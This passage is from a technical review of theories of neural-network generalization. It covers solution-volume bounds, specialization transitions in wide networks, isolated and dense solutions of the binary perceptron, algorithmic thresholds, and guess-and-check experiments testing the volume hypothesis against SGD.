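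Other shapes of s(e) produce other learning curves. If s(e) has two peaks, the test error can drop in two separate steps. But a small peak may not affect the learning curve if the examples needed to eliminate a larger peak at higher error are enough to eliminate the small one too.

The shape of the learning curve can depend on the true rule as well as on the network. Haussler and colleagues consider students that output 1 only when every input in some chosen subset is 1. If the true rule is "always 1", a random example rules out every student whose subset includes an input that is 0 in that example. This removes about half of the remaining inputs from consideration, so with 1,000 inputs, around ten examples leave only the correct rule. If the true rule is "always 0", with the same students and inputs, the very many students with large subsets are almost right, so the error bound falls slowly.

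### A bound for any architecture

For most networks nobody knows s(e). A weaker prediction needs only one number, the prior volume p of all the weight settings that compute exactly the teacher's function. These settings fit every possible training set, so the volume of solutions V can never fall below p. Settings with a test error of at least ε keep, on average, at most a fraction (1 − ε)^P of their volume after P examples. Their expected share of the posterior is therefore at most

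(1 − ε)^P / p.

The average share of the posterior made up of solutions with test error of at least ε becomes small once the number of training examples, P, exceeds roughly ln(1/p)/ε. The test error of a typical solution is therefore at most of order ln(1/p)/P. If ln(1/p) is 100 and there are 1,000 examples, this ratio is 0.1. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives an average posterior share of less than half a percent for solutions with a test error of 10% or more.

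Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, derive a bound of this form by analyzing guess and check, which draws weights from the prior until a draw fits the data. One guess in 1/p computes the teacher's function, so the search ends after at most about 1/p guesses. In effect, it chooses from a list of 1/p functions fixed before seeing the data. For a finite list of candidates, the standard result is an error of about the logarithm of the list's length, divided by P. They show that a random solution has a test error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once P exceeds [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)]/ε. For the numbers above and δ = 0.05, this guarantees an error below about 0.11. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that Yakir Berchenko made essentially the same argument in 2024.

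The bound would be of little use if ln(1/p) grew in proportion to the size of the student. Buzaglo and colleagues show that it need not. They take networks whose weights can have Q different values, zero among them, with every combination equally likely, and a teacher with fewer hidden neurons than the student. The student computes the teacher's function whenever some of its neurons copy the teacher's and the outgoing weights of all the others are zero. The incoming weights of those other neurons can then be anything at all. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases,

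ln(1/p) ≤ (d₀k* + k) ln Q,

where d₀ is the number of inputs and k* and k are the numbers of hidden neurons in the teacher and the student. With 100 inputs, 5 teacher neurons, 1,000 student neurons and 16 weight values, the right side is about 4,160. Roughly 42,000 examples then suffice for a test error of 10%, although the student has 101,000 weights. Counting every weight setting as a separate candidate would give 2.8 million examples.

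For deeper networks, the incoming weights of the copied neurons add a term to the estimate that grows with the student's width. The estimate improves if each neuron also has its own adjustable scale factor, as in some common normalization methods, because setting that one factor to zero switches the neuron off. Continuous weights need a different treatment because the weights that exactly reproduce the teacher function may have zero volume. For a two-layer network, Buzaglo and colleagues no longer assume that weights take a limited number of values, and instead assume that the teacher classifies its inputs with some margin.

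The bound's weak point is its assumption that a teacher exists, meaning a small network that labels the data correctly. For photographs or text, there is no independent way to measure p. If the rule is complicated, p is tiny and the bound is uninformative until the data set is enormous. The bound is also only an upper limit, since functions that differ slightly from the teacher's may add a lot of good volume that p leaves out. Because whether a solution generalizes well depends on the target, Pakman and colleagues conclude that large volumes of good solutions are a consequence of the prior's preference for simple functions and cannot serve as a separate explanation. Their logic seems right, but one still has to calculate the volumes to get a number for the test error.

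### Wide networks with several layers

For a long time, the exact calculations covered only perceptrons, committee machines with a few hidden neurons, and networks simplified in some other way. Very wide networks were tractable because their inner weights effectively stay at their random starting values, but this also prevents them from learning features suited to the task. A series of papers from 2025 covers the harder case in which the number of hidden neurons is proportional to the number of inputs d, and the number of examples is proportional to d², as is the number of weights. The teacher is a random network with the same architecture.

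The first of them, *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025), found two phases in networks with one hidden layer. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to several layers and explained where the phases come from. The teacher's output is the sum of a part that is linear in the inputs, a part that depends on products of two inputs, and parts that depend on products of three or more. The linear part has d unknown coefficients and the quadratic part about d², so a data set of order d² can determine both. The higher parts have far more coefficients, and they act like noise in the labels as long as the student's weights contain no information about the teacher's individual neurons.

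With few examples, the best student therefore learns a quadratic approximation to the teacher, and its neurons do not match the teacher's. This phase is called universal because the student's error does not depend on the detailed distribution of the teacher's weights. Beyond a critical number of examples, the student's neurons begin to line up with individual teacher neurons, which is called specialization. The student then also learns all the higher parts of the function, since the same weights determine every one of them. Physicists had found specialization in small committee machines in the 1990s, but in wide networks it has more stages. The student first matches the teacher neurons that most strongly influence the output, so there is a sequence of transitions if the neurons vary in strength and a single collective transition if they are equally strong. In deeper networks, the layers nearest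 the input specialize with less data than the later ones, and deeper teachers are harder to learn overall.

Barbier and colleagues tested the predicted errors by sampling from the posterior for networks with 150 inputs and 75 hidden neurons, and the results agreed with the predictions. They started the sampler close to the teacher, so the agreement supports the formula for the best achievable error but doesn't show whether a student could reach that error from a random start. In the same comparison, the optimal network had lower error than a model with about three times as many parameters whose inner weights were random and fixed.

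The theory relies on the replica method and on the assumption that the teacher's and students' outputs on a new input are jointly Gaussian, an assumption that simulations support. The earlier two-layer paper reports small but noticeable deviations from the theory near the transitions for some teachers. For three or more hidden layers, the published formulas don't cover standard activation functions. The stated reason is the number of quantities one would have to track, not a limit of the method.

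These predictions are for the Bayes-optimal student, which averages over the whole posterior. Training algorithms may do worse. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) found that practical algorithms can have trouble reaching the specialized solutions in networks with one hidden layer. The later paper argues that for many teachers the time needed to reach them grows exponentially with the number of inputs, particularly when the weights from the hidden neurons to the output take discrete values. The algorithms then settle into unspecialized solutions that appear as metastable states in the same equations, much as the binary perceptron can stay at a test error of 0.2 when the only exact solution left is the teacher.

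## Why algorithms find solutions that are not typical

Algorithms can depart from the volume calculation by getting stuck in a metastable state and never fitting the data, but they can also depart from it when they succeed. The binary perceptron, whose weights are all ±1, is the clearest known case in which the calculation mispredicts the outcome of training. Almost all of its solutions are isolated from one another, but fast algorithms reach a tiny minority that lie close together.

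### Typical solutions are isolated

If a teacher supplies the labels, isolation follows from the learning-curve calculation, in which the examples eliminate the teacher's closest neighbours first. A student that differs from the teacher in k of the N weights disagrees with it on a fraction of about (2/π)√(k/N) of all inputs, so its chance of fitting αN examples is roughly

exp(−(2α/π)√(kN)).

With 10,000 weights and a load of 0.5, the expected number of students that are a given distance from the teacher and fit the data stays below one out to about 20 wrong weights, or 0.2% of the total. Typical solutions have the same empty zone around them, because a teacher drawn from the prior is distributed like a typical solution.

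When labels are random, there is no teacher network to base an argument on. One can still fix the weights first and then draw examples they fit, but this favours data sets with unusually many solutions, and for ±1 weights such data sets are far from typical. Krauth and Mézard's 1989 replica analysis already pointed to isolated solutions, and physicists later made the prediction precise. Gong and Li proved it in October 2026.

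Their theorem measures the distance between two settings by the number of weights in which they differ. For every positive load there are positive constants δ and c such that, for large N, all but a fraction exp(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within distance δN. This holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−c√N) over the data. The theorem covers every margin and any inputs with independent components of mean 0 and variance 1.

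The square root in the rate comes from the closest neighbours. For a given solution w, the sum w · ξ varies between examples on a scale of √N, so around √N of the αN examples lie within a few units of the decision boundary. Flipping one weight changes every sum by about one unit, which gives each of these borderline examples a fixed chance of being misclassified. The neighbour classifies them all correctly with a probability of order exp(−c√N). At distances proportional to N the bound is much stronger, and solutions with exponentially many others around them make up an exponentially small fraction of all solutions.

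The proof has to bound a fraction of solutions, which is difficult because the denominator, the total number of solutions Z, depends on the same random data as the numerator. Gong and Li avoid estimating Z by letting the number of examples follow a Poisson distribution with mean αN and treating each example as the set of weight settings that fit it. The numbers of examples corresponding to different sets are then independent. Adding an example can only remove solutions, so it can only lower the chance that a given neighbour survives and can only raise 1/Z. By the FKG inequality, two quantities that respond to independent variables in opposite directions are negatively correlated, so the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. This separates the neighbour's survival probability from 1/Z, and the rest is close to the calculation for a teacher. A neighbour at distance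 k survives with probability at most exp(−c√(kN)), which for small k/N is small enough to outweigh the number of neighbours at that distance.

### Algorithms that cannot find isolated solutions

*Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) compares this arrangement to a golf course, where a search that moves in small steps gets no sign that a hole is near until it falls in. Two papers from 2026 formalize this intuition in theorems about broad classes of algorithms.

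Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, consider algorithms whose output barely changes when the data change slightly. If G is the table of all inputs, they replace it with

√(1 − η) G + √η G′,

where G′ is a fresh random table and η goes to zero, though more slowly than (ln N)/N. An algorithm is stable if, with probability tending to one, its output moves by a distance that is small compared with √N. For outputs of ±1, this means that only a vanishing fraction of the weights flip. (The stability Δ of an example, from Gardner's calculation, is a separate notion.) Algorithms whose output weights are polynomials in the data are stable up to a degree of nearly N/ln N. The repeated majority votes that Kim and Roche used in 1998 to find solutions at low load are stable too.

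A stable algorithm provably finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. If it finds some solution with probability tending to one, its chance of finding an isolated one tends to zero. Combined with strong freezing (the isolation of nearly all solutions), this means that every reliable stable algorithm finds atypical solutions.

Suppose a stable algorithm nearly always finds an isolated solution. Its outputs on the original and altered data are close, so a small ball around the first output should contain exactly one solution to the altered problem. An isolated solution has almost no margin, because flipping any single weight makes some example fail. Each candidate in the ball therefore solves the altered problem with probability at most about 1/2, and the ball can be split into two parts that each have a fair chance of containing a solution. But neighbouring weight settings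 behave similarly on the data, so a solution in one part makes a solution in the other more likely. If the algorithm succeeds with probability s, the ball contains at least two solutions with probability at least 2s²/9. That probability can be no more than 1 − s, which gives the bound of 0.842 on s.

The bound does not rule out a stable algorithm that finds isolated solutions 80% of the time. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) shows that for a different class, online algorithms, the probability of finding an isolated solution tends to zero. These algorithms fix one weight at a time, whereas "online" usually describes learning from one example at a time. At each step, the algorithm receives one input component of every example and permanently sets the corresponding weight. It may use unlimited memory and computing time. The result holds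 even if "isolated" only means that no other solution lies within a distance somewhat larger than (ln N)⁴.

Once the number of unset weights, r, is smaller than the isolation distance, at most one choice of their signs gives an isolated solution, so the algorithm must get every one right. The remaining input components are statistically interchangeable, and Li and Schoenbach use this to show that a successful algorithm must, in effect, choose the last r signs by a single fixed rule. The sums that these signs contribute to the examples then behave like Gaussian variables. Isolation requires that flipping any of the last r signs violates some example's constraint, which confines the sums to a thin shell at the edge of the allowed region. A Gaussian vector lands in that shell with vanishing probability.

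### How far fast algorithms get

Fast algorithms nevertheless solve the binary perceptron at many loads, but for a long time the proven guarantees were weak. Kim and Roche's method provably works below a load of 0.005, and Li, Schramm and Zhou raised this to 0.1 in 2025. *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026) then gave an online algorithm that works up to at least 0.327 and proved that no online algorithm works above 0.367. The limit arises because choosing each weight's sign can push the examples' running sums in a useful direction only by a fixed total amount, which is spread more thinly when there are more examples.

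Zhang and Li (2026), in *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron*, temporarily allow weights to take any value between −1 and 1. Their algorithm picks a random direction and moves as far along it as it can while still classifying every example correctly by a required margin. Many weights end up at exactly −1 or 1, and the algorithm freezes them. It then lowers the required margin and repeats the step with the weights that are still free. A rounding procedure sets the last few to −1 or 1. Zhang and Li derived equations that predict the fraction of frozen weights after each round, and a numerical evaluation of these equations indicates that the algorithm succeeds at a load of 0.60.

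| Method | Load reached at zero margin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Roche, majority votes | 0.005 | proof |
| Li, Schramm and Zhou, one linear program | 0.1 | proof |
| Jo and Lee, online | 0.327 | proof |
| Zhang and Li, repeated linear programs | 0.60 | numerical evaluation of proven equations |
| Message passing and related heuristics | about 0.75 | experiments |
| Capacity | 0.833 | proof |

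*Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) characterized the best that Lipschitz algorithms can do. The output of a Lipschitz algorithm changes at most in proportion to a change in the data. Zhang and Li count gradient descent in this class and note that nobody has yet computed the class's limit for the binary perceptron at zero margin.

### Dense regions and local entropy

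Physicists had proposed an explanation for these successes a decade before the proofs. In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) explored the space around solutions found by fast heuristic algorithms. With 1,001 weights and a load of 0.4, they started from one of these solutions and flipped one weight at a time, keeping only flips that led to another solution. They could continue until a sizeable fraction of the weights had changed, whereas a typical solution would allow no such flip.

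To describe these regions theoretically, they defined the local entropy of a solution w as

S(w, d) = (1/N) ln n(w, d),

where n(w, d) is the number of solutions that differ from w in a fraction d of the weights. Its upper limit is −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d), which corresponds to every setting at that distance being a solution. With 10,000 weights and d = 0.01, that is about 10^242 settings. Around a typical solution, the calculated local entropy is negative at small d, so there should be no solutions there at all.

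An ordinary volume calculation gives every solution equal weight, so it misses any group that is exponentially rare. Baldassi and colleagues instead weighted each solution by n(w, d)^y. Setting y = 0 gives the ordinary calculation, and larger values of y more strongly favour solutions with many others nearby. They raised y until the entropy of the favoured solutions reached zero, at which point hardly any remain. The densest regions they found exist at every load below capacity, and near their centres almost every weight setting is a solution.

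Up to a load of about 0.77, the local entropy around these centres rises steadily with distance. Beyond that, the curve breaks up and the replica-symmetric calculation becomes inconsistent. The physicists suggest that one huge connected structure splits at this load into separate pieces that are hard to find. The best heuristics stop working at about the same load, which fits this account but does not prove that the split causes them to fail.

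Dense regions can exist because some solutions have a margin. With inputs of ±1, flipping one weight changes an example's stability by 2/√N, or 0.02 for 10,000 weights. A solution with a margin of 0.5 therefore remains a solution no matter which 25 weights are flipped. Gong and Li's theorem still applies to solutions with this margin, and typical ones are far from each other, but there are solutions with smaller margins around them.

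Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved part of this picture in *Binary perceptron*. At sufficiently low loads, there is a wide cluster of solutions, connected by single-weight flips, with two members that differ in nearly all their weights. An algorithm based on majority votes reaches this cluster in time proportional to N². For zero margin, their proof only covers loads up to 1/10,000, far below the loads at which heuristics work. They also showed that almost all solutions with extra margin lie in clusters whose diameter is proportional to N, at any load where such solutions exist. It is still unknown whether the wide cluster disappears at the same load at which fast algorithms fail.

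Gong and Li's theorem also implies that any such cluster must be rare, because every solution in it has a close neighbour. Results are similar for the symmetric binary perceptron, in which each example requires the sum to lie within a band around zero. In *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023) found that its rare high-margin solutions belong to exponentially large clusters. They calculated the cluster sizes rigorously at low load, subject to an assumption about how much the entropy fluctuates.

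*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) reports isolated typical solutions and accessible dense regions of solutions for weights with several discrete levels, not just two. In *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, Scardecchia (2025) found both among the fixed points of a random recurrent network when each neuron's connection to itself is strong enough.

### Lower test error than volume predicts

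The two kinds of solution differ in test error when a teacher provides the labels, although they cannot when the labels are random. Baldassi and colleagues compared the test error of solutions found by a simple heuristic called SBPI with several theoretical curves, using 10,001 weights and 100 runs per load. SBPI's error was clearly below that of a typical solution and closely matched the value calculated for the centre of a dense region. A vote over all solutions had an even lower error. The fast algorithms worked well except between loads of about 1 and 1.5, a range that includes the point at 1.245 where the teacher becomes the only solution.

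Averaging solutions reduces the angle to the teacher, which makes the lower error of solutions in dense regions plausible. If each solution has overlap r with the teacher and overlap q with the others, averaging many of them raises the cosine of this angle from r to r/√q. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) gives the corresponding error, arccos(r/√q)/π, for a vote over the whole posterior, including versions of the posterior that tolerate some training errors. Unlike an isolated solution, a solution in the middle of a dense region has neighbours and resembles their average, so it gets some of this benefit.

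The volume calculation is therefore correct about typical solutions but overestimates the test error of the networks that these algorithms produce. This may not be true for other problems, because the overestimate depends on dense regions being better aligned with the teacher.

### Continuous weights and the maximum margin

The spherical perceptron has no isolated solutions, because its solution set is convex. Training still does not pick a typical one.

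Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when gradient descent minimizes the logistic loss, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest possible margin. The loss on a well-fitted example is about exp(−m), where m is the label times the weighted sum of the inputs. This never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing after every example is classified correctly. As they grow, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the loss. If one example has m = 10 and another has m = 20, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much to the loss, and the weight updates depend almost entirely on it.

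Convergence is slow because the gap shrinks only with the logarithm of the loss. Reducing the loss from 10^−3 to 10^−6 roughly halves the gap, which is one reason to keep training after the training error reaches zero. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the result to linear networks of any depth and a large family of losses, but showed that it does not hold for losses that fall off too slowly. The choice of loss can thus change which solution training reaches, even when the set of solutions, and hence its volume, stays the same.

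At large loads, the maximum-margin solution has a test error of 0.5005/α, according to *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*. This is a fifth lower than the error of a random solution but higher than that of the Bayes-optimal vote. The volume calculation correctly predicts the 1/α decline but overestimates the constant, which is a much milder failure than with binary weights.

### When solutions exist but algorithms miss them

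Practical networks usually have far more weights than the rule they learn would need. In *Learning through atypical phase transitions in overparameterized neural networks*, Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this makes isolated solutions unimportant, using a model where the student's size can vary while the task stays fixed. A teacher with D binary weights labels P random inputs, each with D components. For each input, the student receives only N features and must fit the labels with N binary weights. Each feature is the sign of a random weighted sum of the input's components.

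As the number of weights N increases, solutions appear first, and dense regions of solutions appear only at a larger N. For P = 2D, the replica calculation gives thresholds of P/N ≈ 1.045 for solutions and P/N ≈ 0.906 for dense regions. With P = 2,000 examples, solutions exist from around 1,910 weights and dense regions from around 2,210. Isolated solutions remain the overwhelming majority however large the student becomes.

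Four algorithms were tested on the problem at P = 3D, with D = 201. One was simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer bad moves over time and is designed to sample solutions equally often. The other three were a version of SGD for binary weights, SBPI, and a message-passing method that targets dense regions. None found solutions until N was large enough for the dense regions to appear. At larger N, simulated annealing found solutions whose test error matched the calculated value for typical solutions, while the other three found solutions with much lower test error.

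Simulated annealing could do this only because the networks were small. It stopped finding solutions when Baldassi and colleagues increased all the sizes in proportion. An algorithm that samples by volume does get the error that the volume calculation predicts, but it takes too long to be useful in large networks, and the algorithms that remain fast sample differently.

### Searching for dense regions on purpose

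If dense regions are easier to find and generalize better, an algorithm can aim for them directly. Baldassi and colleagues did this in 2015 with a random search that maximizes local entropy instead of minimizing the number of errors. At each step, the search uses belief propagation to estimate how many solutions lie near the current weights. Belief propagation passes numerical estimates between examples and weights until the estimates stop changing. The search solved the random-label problem up to a load of at least 0.65, in a time that grew almost linearly with the number of weights, whereas the time for simulated annealing grew exponentially.

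Message passing can also find a solution on its own. Ordinary belief propagation estimates, for each weight, the share of solutions in which that weight is +1. Focusing belief propagation, the fourth algorithm in the experiment above, gradually concentrates these estimates on the region with the most solutions until only one weight setting is left.

Entropy-SGD, which Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies the idea to networks with continuous weights. It replaces the loss L(w) with

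−ln ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)|w − w′|²) dw′,

which is low where many nearby settings w′ have low loss. The constant γ sets how near they have to be. The gradient of this expression is γ times the difference between w and the average of w′ under the weighting inside the integral. The algorithm estimates that average by making a series of small noisy steps around w, then moves w towards it. Nothing in the method requires isolated solutions to exist, so its successes are not evidence for them.

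### What carries over to deep networks

Some of the observations extend beyond the perceptron. In their 2015 paper, Baldassi and colleagues trained multilayer networks with about ten million binary weights on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The networks fitted every training image and reached a test error of 1.25%. A random walk from the trained solution through neighbouring ones led to solutions that generalized worse. As in the perceptron, training had evidently found a solution that generalized better than the average in its region.

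In 2022, Baldassi and colleagues moved to continuous weights, training a committee machine with nine hidden units on 10,005 examples using SGD and the focusing version of message passing. Neither algorithm could fit the examples with fewer than about 3,600 weights. At that size, SGD runs from different starting points already ended at solutions far apart. In a convex problem, the solutions shrink to a single point at the size where fitting first becomes possible, so the spread suggests that smaller networks also have solutions that the algorithms miss. With more weights, the solutions became flatter, meaning that random changes to the weights caused fewer errors, and the test error fell.

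Similar patterns appeared in a network with five hidden layers and in a convolutional network for classifying small photographs. Distances were measured after matching up neurons and normalizing their weights, so that symmetric copies of the same network would not count as far apart. In the five-layer network, deliberately bad starting weights led to solutions with higher test error. Because the architecture and data were the same, volume alone cannot account for that difference.

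Design choices also seem to matter. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) cites calculations for simple models in which the cross-entropy loss, ReLU neurons and regularization all make flat regions wider.

The claim that most of a deep network's solutions are sharp and generalize poorly remains a conjecture. These experiments examine solutions that training found, so they provide little evidence about the others. The argument for binary weights counts solutions, so it does not automatically apply to continuous weights, where solutions are measured by volume. A wide region has more volume than a narrow one, and in a space with millions of dimensions the difference can be enormous. Narrow regions can make up most of the volume only if there are enough of them to offset their small size.

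## Testing the idea by drawing weights at random

For a small enough problem, one can find out what fills the solution volume by sampling it with guess and check, which means drawing random weights from the prior until a draw fits the training data. If the volume hypothesis is true and solutions that generalize well fill most of the volume, the networks found this way should do well on new inputs, even though they were never trained.

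### One accepted draw is one posterior sample

Let V be the volume of all solutions, and let B be any set of solutions, such as those with a test error below 10%. For the search to end in B at draw t, the first t − 1 draws must fail and draw t must land in B. This has probability (1 − V)^(t−1) × vol(B). Summing over all t gives vol(B)/V, which is B's share of the posterior. An accepted draw is therefore an exact sample from the posterior for any architecture, and this result doesn't require the replica method or a large-size limit. The average test error of a hundred accepted networks estimates the error of a typical solution to within about a tenth of the spread in error between networks. The fraction of draws that succeed estimates V.

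The drawback is that each sample takes 1/V draws on average. A network that labelled inputs by coin flips would fit 16 two-class examples once in 65,536 draws and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. For real networks, the number of draws grows more slowly once they begin to generalize, because each new example leaves, on average, a fraction of the solution volume equal to the current solutions' average accuracy. But the growth is still exponential. At an accuracy of 83%, each further example raises the expected number of draws by at least a fifth, and a hundred more examples at that accuracy would multiply it by at least 10^8. Having more classes also increases the number of draws, since a random guess among ten classes is right only one time in ten.

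Pakman and colleagues consider guess and check infeasible for more than two classes or for training sets much larger than 32 examples, so they used a different sampling method for larger sets. Guess and check is also infeasible for language models. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw would land near the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a very small language model, with a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000. Other weight settings might perform just as well, but it is hard to see how they could raise the odds enough to make the method practical.

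### Several claims with the same name

Papers use "volume hypothesis" for different claims, and the guess-and-check method tests only some of them. The name comes from Chiang, Ni and colleagues, who proposed in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2022) that neural networks' bias towards good solutions may come from differences in volume between basins of the loss landscape, "with good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes". A basin is a region of weight space around a low point of the loss.

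Pakman and colleagues define the hypothesis by test error, which is the narrow sense used so far. They contrast it with definitions based on the volume of basins with low training loss, as in Scherlis and Belrose's work and in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) by Fan and colleagues. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* defines the hypothesis as the claim that minima that generalize well have much larger volumes than other minima, so any procedure that lowers the training loss will probably find a good one.

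A basin can be larger than any other and still hold only a small share of the total solution volume. Suppose there is one good basin with a volume of 1 and 1,000 bad basins with a volume of 0.01 each. The good basin is a hundred times larger than any bad one, but the bad basins have a combined volume of 10, so guess and check would return a bad solution about 91% of the time.

A basin's volume can also depend on the data set. Fan and colleagues argue that the minima found by training on a small data set have the largest volume in that data set's loss landscape, and that adding data changes which minima are large. So a large basin doesn't guarantee low test error when there is little data.

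Scherlis and Belrose doubt that SGD samples exactly from the posterior, partly because it gets the distribution of weights within a basin wrong. They find it more plausible that the chance of SGD ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to that region's prior volume. Guess and check alone cannot test this because it has no optimizer, so one also has to train networks on the same data and compare the results.

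### Two experiments, two conclusions

Chiang and colleagues made that comparison on pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They used a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for recognizing digits, with more than 10,000 weights. The training sets had 2 to 32 examples and the test set had 10,000. For guess and check, they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1.

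According to Chiang's slides on the paper, the network can fit all the training examples and still misclassify all 10,000 test examples. But random solutions did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that volume alone is enough for a network to generalize when there is little data.

Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, which they computed after normalizing the weights of each layer. They normalized because multiplying the weights of a correct solution in a ReLU network by a large number brings the loss as close to zero as one likes without changing any classification. According to the slides, SGD would do "much much better" without the restriction to similar losses, because most random solutions have higher losses.

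For larger training sets, they replaced guess and check with other gradient-free methods, such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time. Test accuracy was again close to SGD's, but these methods improve step by step from a starting point, so they don't sample solutions in proportion to their volume. According to the slides, these runs don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the main experiment and traced the agreement between the two methods to the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. For each method, they collected 2,000 LeNet networks that correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy when its starting weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting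 weights, SGD averaged 96.3%.

The standard choice, Kaiming initialization, scales each neuron's starting weights down according to its number of inputs. For a neuron with 120 inputs, weights drawn between −1 and 1 are about 4.5 times larger than Kaiming weights, and the excess multiplies from layer to layer. The network's outputs are then so large that the loss is almost zero as soon as every training example is on the correct side of the boundary. The gradients vanish too, so SGD in effect stops early, while some examples are barely on the correct side. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change its classifications. Peleg and Hein tried three uniform priors and one Gaussian, and guess and check had about the same accuracy under all of them.

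The other dispute is about grouping networks by normalized loss. Chiang and colleagues divided the network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). This is meant to correct for how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input, but the Frobenius norm can greatly overstate that. A layer that passes 100 inputs through unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 10, although it amplifies nothing, and dividing by the norms of three such layers would shrink the output by a factor of 1,000. The distortion tends to grow with width, so networks of different widths are not comparable at equal normalized loss.

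Peleg and Hein instead normalized by the largest gradient of the output with respect to the input, taken over all training and test images. At equal loss, random solutions appeared to get better with network width under the old normalization and worse under the new one. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which involves no normalization. Average accuracy is also the right quantity for the volume hypothesis in its narrow sense, which concerns all solutions and not only those with an unusually low normalized loss.

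SGD had higher test accuracy than guess and check at equal loss. Peleg and Hein showed this by stopping well-initialized SGD after one pass through the data, when its normalized losses were in the same range as those of guess and check. Reaching larger margins by training beyond zero training error therefore does not fully explain SGD's advantage. In another test, they started SGD from solutions that guess and check had found. Training improved nearly all of them, and the results were as good as those from ordinary starting weights, so SGD moves away from typical solutions even when it starts at one.

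With these 16 images, typical solutions misclassify about 17% of new inputs and trained networks about 4%. Solutions as good as the trained ones must therefore occupy a small part of the volume, and SGD must favour them. But typical solutions still do far better than a random choice among all functions, which would misclassify 50%. The architecture and prior thus account for a good part of the generalization in this experiment, and SGD removes most of the remaining error.

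### Width helped SGD but not random solutions

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. They used a plain fully connected network, LeNet and a small ResNet (a network with shortcut connections around its layers), on images of the digits 0 and 7 and on photographs of birds and ships. For each method and training-set size, they collected 100 networks that fit the training images, and they repeated this with four different samples of training images.

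Wider networks trained with SGD had higher test accuracy and larger margins. The average accuracy of solutions found by guess and check was nearly the same at all widths, apart from a slight gain among the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10. The volume of solutions, measured by the probability that a random draw fits the data, did not change with width either. These guess-and-check results contradict the earlier claim by Chiang and colleagues that widening a network enlarges the share of good solutions.

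Narrow networks can represent good solutions. When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 examples, it fitted them all and generalized well. Those weights also fit any small subset of the 400, so good solutions exist for the small training set too. SGD doesn't find them with so little data.

Adding layers, by contrast, always made guess and check worse, and it made SGD worse or left it unchanged. Random draws from deeper networks also fitted the data less often. Because depth hurts even without an optimizer, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. Deep networks are known to do well with plenty of data, so Peleg and Hein do not conclude that depth is harmful in general. They speculate that random solutions would also do well with plenty of data, but guess and check takes too much compute to test this.

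### A theorem about width

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the same two variables in matrix factorization, a model simple enough for proofs. The network is a product of weight matrices, possibly with an activation function between them, and the product predicts an unknown target matrix. The training data are measurements of the target, each a weighted sum of its entries with known coefficients. In the simplest case, a measurement reveals one entry. The test error is the error on measurements that the training data leave undetermined.

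Generalization is possible if the target has low rank. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. So if the first row of a 2 × 2 rank-one matrix is (1, 2) and the second starts with 2, the missing entry must be 4. Without the rank assumption, it could be any number.

In a two-layer linear network with k hidden neurons, the product of the weight matrices always has rank one when k = 1, so guess and check would get the missing entry about right. For larger k, each entry of the product is a sum of k random terms with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, the entries become jointly Gaussian as k grows, meaning that every weighted sum of them is also Gaussian. Entries in the same row share some weights, but they are uncorrelated because the other weights in each term are independent with mean zero. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so in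 a very wide network the prior over the product is a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, and knowing three entries gives no information about the fourth.

Alexander and colleagues proved this for networks of any fixed depth with an anti-symmetric activation (σ(−x) = −σ(x)), such as tanh or the linear function. In these networks, requiring randomly drawn weights to fit the training data changes their probability of having low test error by an amount that goes to zero as the width k grows. For Gaussian priors, the change is at most of order 1/√k. Gradient descent can still do well in such networks. If the starting weights are small, the strongest directions of the product of the weight matrices grow fastest, so the product has low rank early in training.

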